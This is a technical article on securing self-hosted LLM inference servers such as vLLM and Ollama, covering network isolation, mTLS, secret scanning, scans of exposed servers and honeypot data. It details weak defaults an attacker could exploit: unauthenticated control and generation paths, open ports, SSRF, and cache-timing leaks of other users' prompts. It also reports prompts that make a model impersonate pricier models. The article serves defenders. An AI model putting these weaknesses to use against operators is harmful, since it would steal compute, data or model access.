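# Securing model-serving endpoints: network isolation, mutual TLS and secret scanning in build pipelines

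## The parts of a model-serving deployment and the three controls

A model-serving endpoint is the network address at which a trained machine-learning model accepts requests and returns outputs. A company that buys access to a model from a provider only uses the endpoint. A company that runs a model itself is also responsible for the program that loads the model, the proxy in front of that program, the storage that holds the model's files, and the automated system that builds and installs the software. Any of these can let an outsider in. *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2025) counted 320,102 language-model services that anyone on the public internet could reach, whether or not the services required a login.

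Operators have three main controls against this. Network isolation limits which machines can connect to each other. Mutual TLS (mTLS) encrypts a connection and requires both ends to prove their identity with a certificate. Secret scanning automatically searches code and build systems for passwords, keys and similar values, so that the operator can deal with them before an outsider finds them. All three are ordinary security practices that predate language models. Model serving is a somewhat special case because the model files are valuable and much of the serving software is designed to run on a private network.

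### An example deployment

The running example is a company with two GPU servers. Each runs vLLM, a widely used open-source inference server, which loads a model and computes its answers. Both servers sit behind one gateway, a proxy that checks callers and forwards only permitted requests. The model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, total 600 GB and are kept in object storage, a cloud service that releases files to any program with the right credential. At full load, the two servers together produce 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or roughly 20 kilobytes of English text per second. A pipeline on a code-hosting company's machines builds the software that the servers run.

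Each server holds a full copy of the weights on eight GPUs, so either server can answer any request. The weights take up 75 GB on each GPU before any working memory, so the example needs GPUs with rather more than 80 GB. For comparison, vLLM's *Architecture Overview* describes a model of about 810 GB spread over sixteen 80 GB GPUs, or roughly 50 GB on each.

### From the client to the GPUs and back

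Suppose a customer's program, the client, has a sentence for the model to finish. It looks up the gateway's public name and opens a connection to port 443. A port is a number that identifies one network service on a machine, so several programs can accept connections at the same address. Port 443 is the usual one for encrypted web traffic.

The client must first verify that it has reached the real gateway. The gateway holds a private key, a long secret number that never has to leave it, and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that a signature was made with the private key, but can't feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A certificate, signed by a certificate authority (CA) that the client already trusts, ties the public key to the gateway's name. The gateway presents this certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key, and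 the two sides agree on a key for encrypting everything that follows. This is ordinary TLS, as web browsers use it. It verifies the gateway's identity but not the client's, so mutual TLS adds the same check for the client.

Most public services identify the client with a bearer token instead, a string that the client attaches to each request. The gateway looks up the token to determine what the caller may do. Anyone with a copy of the token can use the service. Tokens are easier to leak than private keys because the client must send the token with every request, whereas the owner of a private key sends only signatures.

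In one serving stack that Intel documents, the client sends its token over an encrypted connection that ends at the gateway. This common arrangement leaves the prompt readable at the gateway. The prompt also crosses the internal network unencrypted unless the operator sets up a second encrypted connection behind the gateway.

The gateway then routes the request. Red Hat Developer (2026) traces this step for a cluster on Amazon's cloud. A routing rule matches one web path, ending in "/v1/chat/completions", and strips the prefix that only outside callers use. The gateway queries a small scheduling program on port 9002, which picks a running copy of vLLM, and forwards the request to that copy on port 8000. The platform generates its own certificate and key for traffic between its components, and it sets a mutual TLS policy for connections inside the cluster. The public side of the same setup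 uses plain HTTP on port 80, which is fine in a tutorial but in production would send prompts, and any bearer tokens with them, unencrypted across the internet.

vLLM is itself several programs. Gordic, in *Inside vLLM*, follows a request through the code as it stood in August 2025. The API server receives the request, splits the text into tokens and passes them to an engine core. Where there are several engines, it chooses the least busy, by a score of four times the number of waiting requests plus the number running. The engine core schedules the request alongside others and hands the computation to the GPU workers. There is one worker process per GPU, and each has loaded its own share of the weights. The workers run the model again and again, adding roughly one token per pass, until the answer is complete. The tokens then return through the engine core, the API server and the gateway to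 the client.

On one of the example's servers, that makes ten processes: one API server, one engine core and eight workers. The client needs to reach only the API server, and only through the gateway. The other processes communicate over internal channels with very little protection of their own. When a model spans several machines, these channels run over the network and are insecure by default, according to *Security*, a page of vLLM's documentation. The underlying library sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks. Its designers left out authorization for speed and expected operators to supply a private network.

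### Which connections a machine accepts

To receive connections, a program binds to an address and a port. If it binds to 127.0.0.1, the address every machine uses for itself, only programs on the same machine can connect. If it binds to 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections on all the machine's network interfaces, and on a cloud server one of those may face the internet. Ollama, an inference server popular for running models on personal computers, binds to 127.0.0.1 on port 11434 by default. The logs in vLLM's *Using Nginx*, a guide to running two vLLM servers behind one proxy, show vLLM listening on 0.0.0.0, port 8000.

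Binding to every interface lets a gateway on another machine reach the server, but a firewall then has to filter connections by source, destination and port. A sound starting point is a default-deny rule, which blocks every connection that the operator has not explicitly allowed. In the example, the internet may reach the gateway on port 443, and the gateway may reach the GPU servers on port 8000. Apart from administrators' access, few other inbound connections are needed. Outbound connections, or egress, need their own rules because the servers have to fetch the model weights.

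A single command-line option can expose the inference servers directly. vLLM's guide sets up almost the same deployment as the example. Its proxy is Nginx, a common open-source web server, which listens on port 8000 of the host. The two inference servers run in containers, which are isolated packages of software that share one host machine. But the guide's commands also publish the inference servers on ports 8081 and 8082, and Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* explains that Docker makes a published port available on every address of the host unless the operator names one. Anyone who can reach the host can therefore bypass the proxy unless a separate firewall blocks those two ports.

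The proxy does not need the published ports, because containers on the same Docker network can reach each other without them. The guide's proxy also does not check callers or restrict paths, since the guide is about spreading load. If an operator started from the guide's commands and later added careful access checks to the proxy, callers could still bypass those checks through the two published ports.

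### From a developer's laptop to the running server

Software reaches the servers by a different route. A developer copies the code from a shared repository to a laptop, changes a setting and pushes the change back. This starts the build pipeline, the automated system that tests code, builds images and deploys them. Each pipeline job runs on a machine called a runner. At GitHub, a code-hosting company, a hosted runner is normally a new virtual machine that copies the repository, installs tools and runs whatever commands the job contains.

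In the example, those commands build a container image, a file that packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs to run the same way on any suitable machine. The runner uploads the image to a registry, a storage service for images. The GPU servers download the image, start it as a container, and load the 600 GB of weights.

Almost every step depends on a secret, a value that grants access to whoever holds it. The laptop uses one to push code, the runner uses one to upload the image and usually another to restart the servers with the new version, and the servers use one to read the weights. Secrets leak through ordinary work. A developer might paste the storage key into a configuration file to run a test, and the key stays in the repository's history even after it is deleted from the file. A build command might also copy that file into the image, which gives the key to everyone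 who can download the image.

NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024) advises organisations not to trust developers' workstations as part of the build. It also describes attackers who steal credentials from the build system to sign malicious software, and badly configured repositories that let a stranger extract the pipeline's secrets by proposing a change. The NSA warned in 2023 that an undefended pipeline gives attackers a way around an organisation's other security products. In the example deployment, the firewall in front of the GPU servers does not stop hostile code that arrives inside the next image, because the servers fetch that image themselves.

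### What an intruder can want

The weights are the obvious target for theft. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), written with US and allied partners, calls them particularly critical because they embody the computing power, data and research that went into training. It recommends keeping them in a separate, highly restricted part of the network. The harm from theft depends on the model. If the company downloaded public weights and left them unchanged, a thief gains only what was already free. Theft is more serious if the company has trained the weights further on its own data. In the example, copies exist in object storage, in the GPU memory of both servers, and probably on the servers' disks.

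Users' prompts and outputs may matter more to the people concerned. They pass through the gateway and the inference servers as readable text, and they collect in logs. NSA sensibly recommends both logging inputs and outputs to detect attacks and encrypting those logs. Logging without encryption creates another store of private text that someone could steal.

Some intruders only want to use the hardware. Hou and colleagues list GPU hijacking among the risks of open model servers, along with model theft and leaked data. An intruder who can send requests can use up to 5,000 tokens a second at the company's expense, without breaking into anything else.

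Stored credentials are valuable to attackers because of the access they give. A key that gives access to the model weights may also give access to the rest of the company's storage if its creator did not restrict its permissions. An intruder may also want access to a GPU server regardless of the model it serves, because the server is inside the company's network and may be able to reach databases and internal tools that outsiders cannot reach directly.

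### What each control closes and leaves open

| Control | Path it closes | Path it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Direct connections from outside to the GPU servers, the storage and internal ports | Harmful requests from a caller whom the rules permit |
| Mutual TLS | Eavesdropping between machines, and connections from machines without a valid certificate | A flaw in the software behind the connection |
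| Secret scanning | Use of a key left in code, an image or a build log, once the operator has revoked it | Theft of a secret from a running server or runner |

A permitted caller can do a good deal of harm. vLLM can accept a web address in place of an image and fetch the image itself. Its documentation warns that, without a list of allowed domains, a caller can supply an internal address and have the server make a connection that the caller could not. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF), and a firewall that only examines incoming connections won't block it. A caller can also overload the server by asking for too many separate answers in a single request. The default limit is 16,384; the documentation suggests something like 64 or 128 for a public service. Operators have to fix both problems in the gateway or in vLLM's configuration.

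Mutual TLS has a similar limit. It lets a GPU server verify that a connection comes from the gateway, but not that the request is safe. A malformed prompt that can crash or take over the inference server can still do so over an authenticated connection. An intruder who controls the gateway can also use its private key to open connections that look legitimate.

Scanning finds secrets in places they should not be, but an exposed key keeps working until someone revokes it. Scanning also cannot remove the storage key from the GPU servers, because they need a credential to load the weights. Anyone who can run code on a server can usually read what the server reads, so the better protection there is a credential that expires within minutes or hours and only permits reading the weights.

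The controls can partly compensate for one another's failures. A leaked storage key is much less useful to an attacker if the object storage accepts connections only from the two GPU servers. The hosted runner is harder to restrict this way because it is a new machine on someone else's network each time, so the operator cannot easily recognise it by its address. It still has to hold credentials that can change what the servers run.

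## How many inference servers are exposed and what attackers do to them

Researchers can study exposed inference servers in two ways. They can scan the internet and count the servers that respond, which gives a rough number of reachable servers. They can also set up decoys, known as honeypots, that imitate an inference server and record everyone who connects. These give an idea of what strangers try, although there is nothing on them to steal.

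Most of the evidence concerns Ollama, which dominates the counts, is easy to recognise from outside and has no login of its own.

### The largest survey and its correction

Hou and colleagues counted 320,102 services using FOFA, a search engine that scans the internet and stores what each address returns. They chose 15 popular programs, worked out how to recognise each one, for instance by its default port or web page title, and searched FOFA's index as of 20 April 2025 for matches. Ollama made up nearly half of the total, with 155,423 entries, and vLLM had 6,077. The total also includes chat interfaces and 24,531 Jupyter notebooks (interactive programming pages), which are not inference servers. About 41% of the services (129,811) used unencrypted HTTP.

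An index entry only means that something once responded in the expected way. To find out what a stranger could do, the researchers sent requests without credentials to a random sample of the services. In their preprint of May 2025, 309 of 384 sampled Ollama servers answered, or 80.5%. For vLLM it was 10 of 362, or 2.8%. The sample size comes from the standard formula for estimating a proportion p to within a margin e at 95% confidence:

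n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

With p = 0.5, the most cautious assumption, and e = 0.05, n is 384. Solving the same formula for e with the observed 80.5% gives a margin of about 4 percentage points. So if the sample was random and the researchers had counted correctly, between 76% and 85% of all the Ollama entries should have answered.

About 15% of the servers answered. *Mapping the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (Hou, Han and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the preprint, reports 309 answers from 877 servers, or 35.2%. Of those answers, 175 were stock replies with no real content, and removing them left 134, or 15.3%. The researchers then probed all 155,423 Ollama entries and got answers from 22,831, or 14.7%. This is a better figure than the preprint's 80.5%, which was based on the same 309 answers but probably used the wrong denominator.

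The original 4-point margin was calculated correctly, but it covered only sampling error, not a wrong denominator or replies that only looked like answers. The corrected sample agrees with the full probe. Its figure is 15.3% of 877 servers, plus or minus about 2.4 points, and that range includes the full probe's 14.7%.

The rates for other programs fell too. In the table, llama.cpp is another inference server and ComfyUI is a tool for building image-generation workflows.

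| Program | Answered in the 2025 sample | Answered in the full probe (2026 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 309 of 384 (80.5%) | 22,831 of 155,423 (14.7%) |
| ComfyUI | 42 of 375 (11.2%) | 871 of 15,219 (5.7%) |
| llama.cpp | 36 of 353 (10.2%) | 319 of 4,234 (7.5%) |
| vLLM | 10 of 362 (2.8%) | 19 of 6,077 (0.3%) |

The last row doesn't really show that people who run vLLM are more careful. vLLM usually listens on port 8000, but only 189 of the vLLM entries were on that port, and 5,775 were on port 443. Since the search relied partly on page titles, many of these entries may be ordinary websites with "vLLM" in the title, or gateways that reject callers without a token. The two vLLM figures are also hard to reconcile. If only 19 servers in the whole index answered, a random sample of 362 should have contained about one of them, but the preprint found ten. Perhaps most of the servers had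 gone offline between the two counts, or the first count was too high.

The Ollama servers that answered mostly disclosed information about themselves. About 14.5% of all entries returned their software version, and nearly as many listed the models they were running. Only about 300 servers, or 0.2%, responded on the paths that generate text. The number that would generate text for a stranger is probably far higher, because a request has to name an installed model and the researchers describe their probes as read-only. A server that lists its models to anyone will usually also run them for anyone, unless a proxy blocks that path.

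### Why the totals differ

In the other large count, SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, recorded 175,108 Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, reports this as a cumulative total, which includes every host seen in that period, however briefly. About 36% of the hosts appeared exactly once. About 13%, or roughly 23,000, appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76% of all sightings.

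Cumulative totals also count some machines more than once. Home internet connections often change address, and a scanner that identifies hosts by address counts each new address as a new host. This could matter a good deal here, because SentinelLABS traced 56% of the hosts to fixed-line telecom networks, a category that includes home internet providers.

Shodan, another search engine for internet-connected machines, gives much lower figures. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) found nearly 20,000 Ollama servers listed there. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* describes an independent researcher's count of over 25,000 from Shodan in April 2026. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives a still lower figure, from a scanner that looks for servers without a login. *OllamaDrama* also cites a scan by Xu and colleagues that found 152,137 servers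 over 362 days, which is close to the SentinelLABS total and, like it, cumulative.

| Count of Ollama servers | What it includes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Every host seen at least once in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Hou and colleagues | Every entry in FOFA's index, April 2025 | 155,423 |
| insecurestack | Shodan's index, April 2026 | Over 25,000 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | Hosts seen more than 100 times | About 23,000 |
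| Hou and colleagues | FOFA entries that answered a probe | 22,831 |
| Elzer and colleagues | Shodan's index, 2026 | Nearly 20,000 |
| LeakIX | Servers without a login, February 2026 | 12,269 |

The five lower figures all fall between 12,000 and 25,000. Some of that agreement is luck, since the definitions differ and the counts were taken up to a year apart. But that range is still a much better guess at how many Ollama servers a stranger could use on a given day than a figure of 150,000 or more.

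Search indexes contain many junk entries. Only 32,355 of FOFA's Ollama entries were on Ollama's default port, 11434, where one would expect nearly all of them. In the same survey, a single domain, nellasushi.es, accounted for 6,206 supposed services on two addresses, including ComfyUI, llama.cpp, vLLM and a chat program called Jan. Hou and colleagues suggest that automated hosting with prebuilt images explains such clusters, but two addresses probably don't lead to 6,206 separate model services. One machine that returns a different canned page for each of many hostnames would produce the same index entries.

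Indexes also make it hard to measure growth. Cisco's security researchers found only 1,139 Ollama servers on Shodan in September 2025. That was almost certainly a severe undercount, because SentinelLABS and Censys were seeing a persistent group of about 23,000 hosts in scans that overlapped with Cisco's. The April 2026 figure is about 22 times Cisco's. insecurestack attributes some of the increase to better indexing but treats most of it as real growth, which seems unlikely given the undercount. Shodan's later figure of nearly 20,000 is lower than the one from April. The published counts don't show whether exposure grew during 2026.

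### What the exposed servers run, and for whom

Most exposed Ollama servers run small models that anyone can download. In the SentinelLABS data, the most common families were Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2. The most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of hosts, and smaller models were nearly as common. Apart from the privately trained models that LeakIX mentions, these servers are valuable to attackers for their computing time.

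Many of the servers are idle. The insecurestack article reports that, of 254 hosts queried in the European Union, 8 to 12% had a model loaded in memory at any one time, or roughly 20 to 30 servers. The others would normally load a model when someone asked for it. SentinelLABS identified a more attractive group of about 5,000 hosts, which were online 87% of the time and had an average of 1.8 models running.

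SentinelLABS considers "tool calling", which 48% of the hosts advertised, the greatest danger. It lets a model trigger functions in the surrounding software, such as reading a file or searching a database. An outsider who can send prompts to a model with access to internal files may be able to read those files too. But the label that Ollama returns only shows that a model supports tool calling, not that the owner has connected any tools, and many recent models carry the label by default. The 48% is therefore an upper limit, and the real share of dangerous set-ups could be much smaller.

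The biggest gap in the scanning evidence is that it doesn't show who would be harmed. SentinelLABS found about a third of the hosts on large cloud platforms and another third on telecom and home networks, and could not classify 16%. Hou and colleagues could not separate companies from hobbyists either. A server rented from a German hosting company could be running a student's side project or processing a bank's customer data, and the two would look identical in a scan. If nearly all of the 20,000 or so servers belong to hobbyists, the main harm is some wasted electricity and slower computers, but if even 2% belong to companies, about 400 company servers are exposed.

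Scans also miss servers on private networks. If the example company sets up its firewall correctly, its two GPU servers will not appear in these counts, and a scanner will find at most the gateway. Nobody knows how many private inference servers exist, so nobody can calculate what fraction of operators mistakenly expose one. Scans also provide no information about intruders already inside a company's network.

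### What strangers do when they find one

The best public data on this comes from the paper OllamaDrama. Elzer and colleagues built a decoy that copies Ollama's interface but has no model behind it, and ran four copies for 84 days, from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Two were at a cloud company in Frankfurt and two on a university network. At each site, one decoy gave fixed replies. The other tracked each visitor's session, so a model the visitor "downloaded" then appeared in its list of models, and it could answer simple sums.

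The four decoys recorded 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses, an average of about 866 requests per decoy per day, or one every 100 seconds. If the example company accidentally exposed its vLLM ports to the internet, it might receive similar traffic, which would barely affect a server that produces thousands of tokens a second.

Traffic varied widely between decoys, from about 244 requests a day to about 1,859. A single address sent one decoy 63,690 requests, more than a fifth of all those recorded in the study, while the median visitor to a decoy sent two or three. Decoys with fixed replies received more than twice as many requests as the more sophisticated ones, a difference the researchers attribute to automated retries. The number of requests therefore partly reflects how poorly a decoy responds. The number of distinct addresses, which was about the same for both kinds, is a better measure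 of interest.

About 79% of the requests were only for the software version, the list of models or similar information. Some came from Shodan, Censys and other services that index the whole internet, and some from people looking for targets. A single request for a list of models looks the same in either case, so this traffic can be called scanning, but not every request can be called an attack.

Another 19% asked the decoy to run a model, which a legitimate indexing service has little reason to do. Most of the prompts were simple tests of whether a real model was answering. Of the 52,994 requests to the main text-generation path, 31,639 were arithmetic problems such as "What is 7 multiplied by 8?", and thousands more asked the model to repeat a phrase or reverse a string of letters. Only 19 requests on any path asked for plainly harmful material, such as a drug recipe. Requests for computer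 code were also rare, at 51.

Failing the arithmetic test gives a decoy away, and a visitor who wants free computing will then leave. The study could therefore record only the first few minutes of an intrusion. On a working server, weeks of use might follow, so the study doesn't show that strangers rarely put open servers to real work.

The remaining 1.4% of requests (3,983) tried to download, create, upload or delete models. Nearly all were downloads, and they came from just 45 addresses. More than half of the downloads (2,232) used names that looked like test probes, apparently to check whether the server would accept commands from strangers. About 1,500 were for real models, including 501 for "abliterated" models, which have been altered so they no longer refuse harmful requests.

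Clear attacks were a small part of this traffic. About a hundred requests contained a file path or web address in place of a model name. Some paths pointed to cloud credentials, private keys or the machine's password file. Some addresses pointed to services that only the server itself could reach, which is the SSRF technique. Other visitors tried to plant cryptocurrency-mining code, and 27 requests were attempts to create a model that would ask its users for a bitcoin donation. One sender tried at least half a dozen known flaws in a row and labelled several attempts with vulnerability catalogue numbers, some of which do not exist or refer to unrelated software.

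The proportion of hostile requests, a few hundred out of 290,887, is not a good guide to the risk. An attacker needs only one request to succeed, and harmless scanning requests lower the proportion without making the hostile ones less dangerous. The four decoys had no real flaws, so they also can't show how often such attempts work.

A second decoy study, *InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026), found the same general mix. It imitated 14 AI services on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026, and the first probes arrived within hours. The server received 24,192 requests (about 432 a day) from 2,342 addresses, 71% of which sent only one request. *InferD* is presented as a test of the researchers' software and makes no claims about the internet as a whole, which is sensible with only one server.

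Three IP addresses sent 601 requests to an imitation of LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests on to many model providers. Each request contained a program designed to search the machine for about 80 settings in which people store keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud and other services, and to obtain the machine's own cloud identity. A second version appeared three days after the first and added support for Microsoft's cloud, so somebody was evidently maintaining the program. The decoy never ran the code, so the program collected nothing, and nobody used any of the fake keys that the researchers had planted.

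### Theft and resale of model access

A gateway like LiteLLM is a better target than most Ollama servers because it usually holds keys for commercial models. An attacker who controls it can use far stronger models than a home computer could run, and the provider bills the gateway's owner. Security companies call this LLMjacking. It doesn't always require a stolen key, because an attacker can send prompts through a gateway that accepts requests from anyone.

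GreyNoise, a company that sells data on internet scanning, has recorded a search for such gateways. Its *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* reports 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama decoys between October 2025 and January 2026 and describes two distinct campaigns. In the first, the senders tried to make servers connect to outside addresses, partly through Ollama's feature for downloading models. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* adds that they used a public security-testing service to see which servers connected, and that activity rose sharply over Christmas. Legitimate testers use the same kind of service, so its use alone does not show that the senders were criminals.

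The second campaign tried more than 70 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Security Boulevard's *Attackers Probing Popular LLMs Looking for Access to APIs* (2026). The senders were looking for misconfigured proxies that would pass their requests on to a paid service. GreyNoise attributes about 80,000 requests to this search. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* quotes GreyNoise's assessment that a professional group was building a list of targets. This is plausible because the group's computers overlapped with ones that GreyNoise had already linked to scanning for known software flaws. However, GreyNoise's decoys could only record the search, and nearly all of the "attack sessions" would count as scanning or testing by OllamaDrama's standard.

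The evidence for what attackers do with exposed servers comes mainly from Pillar Security, which sells security products. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes an organised trade in stolen access. Its evidence includes 35,000 sessions that Pillar's decoys recorded in December 2025 and January 2026. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes how the trade works. One group of machines scans for exposed AI services. Another, linked to a site called silver.inc, sends test requests to find out which ones work. The site then sells discounted access to more than 30 model providers.

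This would explain much of the odd traffic in the decoy studies, because a reseller has to know which model a server runs and would want to check regularly that it still works. OllamaDrama also reports 172 requests that told the model to pretend to be Kimi K2.7 Code or GLM 5.2, two more capable models. A dishonest seller could use that instruction to pass off a small, free model as an expensive one. Elzer and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and a prankster could have sent the same requests.

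A marketplace is stronger evidence of harm than any number of scans, because it must have working access to sell, but its existence doesn't show how large the trade is. Decoys have no customers or bills, so they cannot show how many owners have lost money or how much. Those figures would have to come from the owners or the model providers.

At least one attack on a real server left a trace. ComfyUI keeps a history of submitted jobs, and some exposed servers let anyone read it. In one such history, Hou and colleagues found a job containing code that would give an outsider a command line on the server. It is unclear whether the attack succeeded, because the entry also contains an error message and the researchers did not test whether attacks on the servers they found would work.

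## What serving software leaves open by default

An operator can find out what a stranger could reach by listing every port the deployment accepts connections on, who needs each one, and what checks the caller. The list below covers the example deployment and assumes that the company starts vLLM with its default settings and adds an API key, which works as a bearer token.

| Port | Who needs it | What checks the caller |
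|---|---|---|
| 443 on the gateway | Customers | The gateway, by token |
| 8000 on each GPU server (vLLM's web interface) | The gateway | The API key, on some paths only |
| PyTorch's coordination port on each GPU server | vLLM's own processes on that server | Nothing |
| Remote login on every machine | Administrators | The operating system |
| 14579 and 29500, for sharing work between servers | Nobody, because each server works alone | Nothing, but the default address is 127.0.0.1 |
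| vLLM's gRPC port | Nobody | Nothing, but the port stays closed unless the operator sets one |

PyTorch's port is the easiest to miss. vLLM runs models with the PyTorch library, whose "distributed" component coordinates the worker processes on the eight GPUs. When the workers find each other over TCP, they use a TCPStore, a small shared table that one process keeps and the others read. According to vLLM's security guide, the store listens on all network interfaces by default, and vLLM uses the distributed component even when everything runs on one machine. PyTorch's developers intend the store to listen on all interfaces.

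A company could bind vLLM's web interface to a private address and still have another service open on a public one. An audit that reads only vLLM's configuration can easily miss that service, so the operator has to list the open ports using the operating system's tools.

### What vLLM's API key covers

The API key doesn't protect the whole of port 8000. vLLM requires the key for paths that begin with /v1, /v2 or /inference, and answers requests on other paths without it. These are the main groups of paths on a server that generates text:

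| Paths | Purpose | Who needs them in the example | Key required |
|---|---|---|---|
| /v1/chat/completions, /v1/completions, /v1/models | Answering prompts and listing models | Customers | Yes |
| /invocations | The same functions, in the format of Amazon's SageMaker hosting service | Nobody | No |
| /score, /rerank, /classify, /pooling | Other kinds of model output | Nobody | No |
| /pause, /resume, /abort_requests | Stopping and restarting work | Administrators at most | No |
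| /init_weight_transfer_engine, /update_weights | Replacing the weights of a running model | Nobody | No |
| /health, /ping | Reporting whether the server works | The gateway | No |
| /version, /load, /tokenize | Reporting details and splitting text into tokens | Administrators, occasionally | No |

The /invocations path largely defeats the purpose of the key because it leads to the same functions as the protected paths without requiring it. Anyone who can reach port 8000 can therefore generate as much text as a customer with a key. Some functions also have two addresses with different rules. For example, /score works without the key that /v1/score requires.

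The control endpoints, which change the server's state instead of answering a prompt, can do more damage. One request to /pause would stop one of the example's two servers and cut the company's capacity from 5,000 tokens a second to about 2,500. The /update_weights endpoint is for reinforcement learning, where a training program repeatedly sends new weights to a running server, so a company that only serves a finished model doesn't need it.

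Several riskier functions are off by default. In development mode, vLLM adds a path, /collective_rpc, that lets callers run any engine method without a key. Two separate settings allow callers to load LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. The key does cover the adapter paths, because they begin with /v1, but vLLM doesn't distinguish between a customer's key and an administrator's. If the company turned this feature on and gave customers the key, any customer could change the model for everyone. Only the gateway should hold the key, and it then has to decide which paths each customer may use.

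An operator can install a vLLM plugin that adds new web paths. If those paths don't begin with a protected prefix, the plugin has to check requests itself. A plugin can also silently replace an existing /v1 path, because vLLM doesn't look for conflicts. vLLM loads only the plugins of this kind that the operator names, which limits the risk to software that somebody chose to install.

vLLM's guide also contradicts itself about one path. It lists /inference/v1/generate among the protected paths and again among the ways to bypass the key. The path is off in a standard set-up, but anyone who turns it on should test it.

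Sending one request with no key and another with a wrong key tests whether a server checks keys. A successful request with the right key proves very little, because a server that ignores keys would accept it too. The inference server mistral.rs, for example, does not validate keys, according to mistral.rs' *Configure the HTTP server*. OpenAI's client library won't start without a key, so programs that use it always send one, and everything appears to work.

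### What customers can learn about each other

Customers who share a server can learn something about each other's prompts, even if every path requires an API key. vLLM stores the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second answer starts sooner. A customer can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send the guess, and time the response to see whether it was right.

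vLLM's guide cites research that used timing to detect stored openings, with an AUC of 0.99 for shared openings of eight tokens. Given one request with a stored opening and one without, an attacker could use timing to tell which is which about 99% of the time. The attacker still has to guess the text, which is much easier for a standard form with one unknown field than for a private letter.

vLLM's remedy is a "cache salt", a secret random value that goes into the label of the stored results. Only requests with the same salt can share them. The gateway could add a different salt for each customer, at the cost of slower answers when many customers' prompts begin with the same long instructions. vLLM uses no salt by default. That is reasonable for a server with one internal application, but not for one shared by competing companies.

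Images can cause a more direct leak. A caller may attach its own identifier to an image so that vLLM can avoid processing the file again. If two callers use the same identifier for different images, the later caller receives an answer based on the earlier caller's image. If callers supply no identifier, vLLM tells images apart by their content, which avoids the problem.

### When a model spans several servers

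The example's two GPU servers work independently, so they don't need to send each other prompts. If the company chose a model too large for one server's eight GPUs and ran it across both, the servers would need an isolated network, because vLLM doesn't protect the traffic between them. Isolation doesn't encrypt that traffic, so organisations that must encrypt data in transit also have to add encryption outside vLLM, for instance with a proxy beside each server that sets up mutual TLS.

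gRPC, a common way for programs to call functions on other machines, adds another route in. vLLM's gRPC port has no authentication or encryption, and the API key does not apply to it. Anyone who can reach the port can generate text, pause the engine or start a weight update that the operator has configured. It binds to the same address as the web interface, so if vLLM accepts web requests on all interfaces, it accepts gRPC calls on all of them too.

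vLLM can use Ray, a framework for running code across a group of computers, to manage workers on several machines. According to Ray's security guide, anyone who can reach its dashboard, job service or client port can run arbitrary code on the whole group. These services are meant to run the code users send them, so this isn't a flaw in the usual sense.

vLLM therefore treats every machine in a Ray cluster as equally trusted. It copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables to the workers on other machines, and operators often keep storage keys and access tokens in those variables. An operator can list names that vLLM should not copy, but a forgotten name means a copied secret. Keeping secrets out of the main process's environment is more reliable.

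### Defaults across frameworks

Other serving software has similar gaps. The comparison below includes SGLang, an open-source inference server similar to vLLM, as well as NVIDIA's Triton inference server and Intel's OpenVINO Model Server. SGLang's *Server Arguments* lists its network settings, while NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* covers Triton and OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* covers OpenVINO Model Server. Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* confirms that vLLM sets no encryption key by default.

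| Software | What listens by default | Authentication | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Port 8000, all interfaces | Off; optional key for some paths | Off; optional TLS |
| Ollama, native program | Port 11434, 127.0.0.1 only | None | None |
| Ollama, official container command | Port 11434, all the host's addresses | None | None |
| SGLang | Port 30000, 127.0.0.1 only | Off; optional keys | Off; optional TLS |
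| Triton | Web, gRPC and metrics services | Off; optional shared secrets for chosen functions | Off; optional TLS and mutual TLS for gRPC |
| OpenVINO Model Server | Web and gRPC services, not limited to 127.0.0.1 | Off; optional key for paths under /v3 | None |
| Ray | Several services, with different addresses | Off; optional token | Optional TLS for gRPC |

None of them checks callers by default. The main difference is whether a new installation accepts connections from other machines.

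Ollama has two rows because sources disagree about whether it listens publicly, which depends on how it was installed. Ollama's *FAQ* says the native program binds to 127.0.0.1. For containers, Ollama's official instructions use the option "-p 11434:11434", which names no host address, so Docker opens the port on all of the host's addresses. Wiz, a cloud security vendor, also describes the container as listening on 0.0.0.0 and says the server runs as root, with full control inside the container.

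By default, the native program accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but a container started with the official command is open to anyone who can reach the host, unless a firewall blocks the port. Changing the port option to "-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434" limits access to the host itself.

Ollama's native program can also become public while it is still bound to 127.0.0.1. The Ollama FAQ has a sample Nginx configuration that accepts unencrypted connections on port 80 and forwards every path to Ollama without authentication. The FAQ also gives one-line commands for two tunnelling services, which can give a program on a laptop a public address. In each case Ollama receives only a local connection from the proxy or tunnel, so an audit of its binding would not reveal the exposure.

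A web browser can also expose a local model server to outsiders. OSV's *CVE-2024-28224* (2024), an entry in an open database of software flaws, describes a DNS rebinding weakness in Ollama before version 0.1.29. In DNS rebinding, a malicious website changes the address behind its own name to one on the visitor's machine or network. The browser then treats the local server as part of the site and lets the site's code communicate with it. Outsiders could use this to chat with a model or delete it.

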